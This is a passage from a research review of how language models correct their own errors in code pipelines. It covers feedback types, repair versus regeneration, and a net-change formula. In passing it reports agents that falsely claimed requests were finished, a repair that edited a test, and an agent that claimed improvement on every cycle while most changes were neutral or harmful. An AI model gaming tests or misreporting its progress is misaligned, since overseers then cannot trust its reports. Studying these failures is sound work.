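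Earlier researchers had reported gains on the same tasks because they used the known answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Stopping at a right answer sets a to 1 in the formula, so correction can never make a right answer wrong.

They also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to a weak starting prompt. The task was to write text that included every concept in a long list, but only the feedback prompt made this requirement clear. When the starting prompt also made it clear, a single answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

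For code, running tests can show which programs need repair. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) gave models the failed tests and compared repairing programs with writing more of them. On one set of problems, GPT-4's pass rate was 5% higher than with independent attempts when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but 3% lower when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each. GPT-4's explanations of what had gone wrong limited its repairs. When human programmers wrote the explanations instead, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

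Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed this literature and identified three conditions under which self-correction works:

- reliable feedback comes from outside the model, such as from a code interpreter
- the model has had large-scale training in correction
- the task is unusually easy to check, for example because the answer splits into parts that the model can verify separately

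They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks from its own prompted feedback.

#### What has held up

The advice to use outside feedback has held up well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends allowing another attempt only when an outside observation, such as a compiler message or a failed test, adds new evidence. A second model's critique counts only if that model had access to such an observation.

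A measured gain after revision may come from a change in the answer's format rather than its content. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates the two. If a program can't parse the first answer but can parse the revised one, the revision counts as a correction even if the reasoning hasn't improved. In the small and mid-sized models the paper covers, format accounted for nearly all the variation in apparent gains. A code pipeline could make the same mistake by counting a repaired JSON reply as a repaired function.

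It is less clear whether stronger models are better at fixing their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model each corrected a share of their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek was more accurate. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper. With only three models, this is a hypothesis at best. It also didn't hold for the terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied, where stronger models repaired more of the errors that a test run had exposed.

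### Locating one's own errors

A model that finds the exact step where it went wrong can keep the sound work before it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested this with eight open models on maths, science and common-sense questions. The model writes its reasoning one step at a time and then:

1. judges whether its answer is right, and stops if it thinks so
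2. looks for the first faulty step
3. deletes that step and everything after it
4. continues from the remaining steps and judges the new answer

A restart from before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one that kept the error. Three Claude models identified where the first error was, so the labels may contain mistakes. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, the method improved results by 15% to 31%.

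Without that help, the models judged their own answers correctly 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the round. In later rounds they flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised far fewer of the right ones.

Part of the collapse is probably a selection effect. Answers that the model accepts leave the loop, so the correct answers that remain in later rounds tend to be ones it has trouble recognising as correct. Whatever the cause, a sound artifact that has already failed several rounds of a pipeline is likely to fail again, and each new correction could break it.

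Overall, the models fixed 10.8% of the answers that were initially wrong and broke 3.9% of those that were initially right. If both rates stayed the same, self-correction would help a model that starts below about 73% accuracy and hurt one that starts above it. A model that starts at 50% would gain about 3.5 points, and one that starts at 90% would lose about 2.4. The rates would probably change with the model and the difficulty of the questions. None of the questions involved code.

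### Telling an agent only that it failed

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* provides similar evidence for code. It tests coding agents on chains of 20 consecutive requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request builds on the code the agent left behind, and hidden tests check the result.

In one experiment, when an agent had wrongly reported a request as finished, the researchers replied in the same conversation that external verification had failed, without saying why. They also told the agent not to modify or create test files, which rules out repairs like the edited refund test. In one attempt, five models repaired 29% to 45% of these mistakes. Starting a new conversation without the message didn't help, so the gain came from the verdict.

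The full benchmark starts a new conversation for every request, so an agent that gets the message has no memory of writing the code. In that setting, for each of ten agents, one repair attempt after a failed request raised the share of chains that ended with all tests passing by 1 to 22 percentage points. But the share of chains in which an agent broke a test that had passed also rose, by 3 to 9 points. For four of the ten agents, that rise was clearly larger than chance would explain.

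Models seem to repair more of their mistakes in the original conversation than in a new one. When the message named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of its mistakes in the same conversation and 28% in a new one, and Kimi K3 repaired 47% and 33%. The mistakes weren't the same in both settings, so the gap is only approximate. A gap makes sense, though, because an agent in a new conversation has to work out what the code does before it can fix it.

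A new conversation avoids self-attribution bias, but the original conversation has information that helps with the repair. A pipeline can get both advantages by running the check in a new conversation and sending the result back to the original one for repair.

#### How often a false alarm breaks sound code

The researchers also measured d directly by sending the failure message to agents whose work was correct. When the message came in the same conversation, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra nearly always changed something but broke the code less than 2% of the time. In new conversations, agents broke a passing test after 3.5% to 11.4% of these false alarms.

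These rates are well below the 30% in the invented example. The agents could run the project's existing tests after a change, but a validator that returns revised code in a single call can't. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.02, the break-even point rises from 85% to about 98%, so corrections would help nearly any generator.

However, all the other failure messages were correct, because they came from hidden tests. A model reviewer would raise many more false alarms and miss many real faults. When the same ten agents reviewed finished code, the lenient agents accepted 77% to 95% of wrong implementations, and the strict agents rejected 41% to 58% of correct implementations.

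### What feedback should contain

Repeating a bare rejection is an inefficient way to get a repair. In the original conversation, eight rounds of "verification failed" brought the repair rate to 54% for GPT-5.6 and 59% for Kimi K3, and naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three of those rounds. In new conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its mistakes with the failing tests named and 17% without, but naming them also raised the share of attempts that broke a protected test from 7% to 12%.

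Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, studied the parts of a useful feedback message separately. Two small models played 50 text-based games, writing a short plan of commands for each. Ordinary code rejected any plan with an invalid command, and the model had up to four calls to produce a valid plan.

| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
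|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command, in JSON | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same three items, in JSON | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all the gain came from the list of valid alternatives, and whether the feedback was prose or JSON made almost no difference. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight didn't help the models that saw only the error message.

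The game can list the commands it would accept, which is close to giving the answer. A code validator can rarely give that much help. It could report that the refund function returns the wrong amount, but there is no short list of valid functions for it to provide. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 programming tasks with one visible test each. Qwen passed every visible test on the first attempt, so it received no feedback on the one program that failed a hidden test.

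Other results suggest that a precise diagnosis sometimes adds nothing. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), retries with feedback recovered 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3% for new attempts without feedback. But feedback meant for a different type of failure and a fixed template for the task each recovered 86.1%. The improvement evidently came from the general guidance. A team should compare its validator's reasons with a generic reminder of the requirements before concluding that the reasons help.

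### Keeping the original as a candidate

Better feedback aims to increase r, the share of flawed artifacts that get repaired. Another approach is to reduce the harm from bad repairs by making them compete with the original. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, do this for generated code. A model writes five programs and, acting as a verifier, picks the best. If it gives all five low scores or can't judge enough of the requirements, it writes three more:

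- a repair of the best program
- a repair of the runner-up
- a new solution with a different approach

The repair prompts describe the verifier's complaints as hypotheses, so the model can ignore an unfounded one. The system drops any new program that doesn't compile, fails a public test or duplicates an earlier one. The verifier then chooses among the remaining programs and the original winner.

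With Gemma 4 31B, this method solved 88.9% of 1,055 programming problems, compared with 87.6% for a method that only chose among the original five programs. Across the 16 combinations of two models and eight benchmarks, this method did better in nine, tied in four and did worse in three. The two methods also score programs differently, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference.

Selection still matters when programs are repaired. For 117 problems, all five of Gemma's original programs were wrong, and the method solved 18 of these. But it also returned a wrong program for 18 problems where at least one original was right, so it solved the same number of problems as a perfect selector would have without any repairs.

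The gain of 1.3 points isn't comparable to the 42 to 44 points from structured feedback. Ray and Goyal used a validator that was always right about which commands were valid, and their models started from a very low success rate. Tomihari and Ichikawa's model had to judge its own programs and was already solving most of the problems. Their safeguard is also useful with any kind of feedback, because keeping the original until a repair has proved better has no downside.

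### Repairing or starting again

Experiments that compare repair with a fresh attempt disagree, partly because they use different models and different kinds of faulty code.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on short Python problems. Starting over without showing the model its failed program worked best for the two smaller models and tied for best with the largest, and it used two to six times fewer tokens. Giving a model real test output helped no more than telling it that the program had failed. Models shown their previous program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they weren't shown it.

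Rewriting only the suspicious part can also work badly. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026), 16 attempts to replace the part of a program that the tests pointed to fixed 6.8% of cases, while the first complete rewrite fixed 10.1%. Localized repair did better only when the budget was too small for a single complete program.

Stronger models tend to favour repair:

- *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares the two methods with four models on HumanEval. Repair matched or beat new attempts for every model except the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters, and saved 11% to 54% of the tokens.
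- In *Solvita* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 82% of problems on one benchmark by patching its programs and 76% by rewriting them. The rewrites often broke something that the earlier draft had got right.
- *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) covers programs for AI chips that were already close to working. One targeted repair fixed 18 of 27, while three complete regenerations fixed 11.

A repair is most likely to succeed when the model is capable and the code is nearly right, as with the refund function, which is missing one multiplication. Success is less likely when the function is based on a misreading of the whole request, and showing that function to the model again may lead it to repeat the misreading.

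### Comparing three policies

After a fail verdict, a pipeline can adopt the validator's correction, send only the reason back to the generator, or discard the artifact and generate another. The net-change formula can compare all three. For regeneration, suppose every new attempt is sound with the same probability p. Then r = p and d = 1 − p, and the formula reduces to:

net change = p(1 − p)(a − b)

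This can't be negative if the validator passes sound artifacts more often than flawed ones. The table uses the same validator as before (a = 0.8, b = 0.3) and one correction per rejected artifact.

| Policy | r | d | Sound afterwards, from 30% | Sound afterwards, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the correction | 0.5 | 0.3 | 52.7% | 88.1% |
| Send back the reason | 0.46 | 0.014 | 52.5% | 93.0% |
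| Regenerate once | p | 1 − p | 40.5% | 94.5% |

The rates for adopting the correction are invented. The rates for sending back the reason come from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, where GPT-5.6 worked in its original conversation. These rates are optimistic because the r of 0.46 comes from messages that named real failing tests, while the d of 0.014 comes from false alarms that gave no reason. A false but specific reason could lead an agent to break more code.

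The figures for regeneration are optimistic too, because flawed artifacts tend to come from hard tasks. If a generator always solves 90% of its tasks and never solves the rest, regenerating neither helps nor harms, but an adopted correction can still break a sound artifact on an easy task.

Regeneration is therefore a good default when the generator is usually right and the artifact takes little compute to produce. Sending back the reason is better when most artifacts are flawed, or when the reason contains a fact the generator didn't have, such as a test result. But a wrong fact can make the artifact worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an incorrect expected value in a test can push each revision further from correct behaviour while the loop appears to be making progress.

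Adopting the correction saves a model call and may be the best choice for small, mechanical fixes that a program can confirm. The evidence doesn't support adopting corrections without testing them. The successful repairs in these experiments came from systems that tested the result afterwards, and the best-supported gains depended on feedback that a single validation call doesn't get.

### Checking an adopted correction

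A correction is less likely to be sound than an ordinary artifact from the same pipeline. In the example with 900 sound artifacts out of 1,000, the validator returns 250 corrections, of which 161 (64%) are sound. If the same validator checked those corrections and its errors were independent, 83% of those it passed would be sound, compared with 96% of the originals it passed. Its errors probably wouldn't be independent, because the model would be judging code it had just written.

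*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore treats any modified artifact as a new candidate to which the old verdict no longer applies. It should undergo every check that the original did, along with the tests as they stood before the correction. The chip-program repairs had to pass three such checks, for numerical accuracy, full coverage and the integrity of the result. Running the original and the correction on the same inputs, as Jin and Chen's filter does, also shows when a correction changed nothing.

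The pipeline should also keep the best version so far. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent tried to improve its work over 54 cycles and judged the results itself. The agent reported an improvement every time, and the pipeline accepted every change, but 56% of the changes made no difference or made the work worse. By the end, the quality of the work was 19% below its peak.
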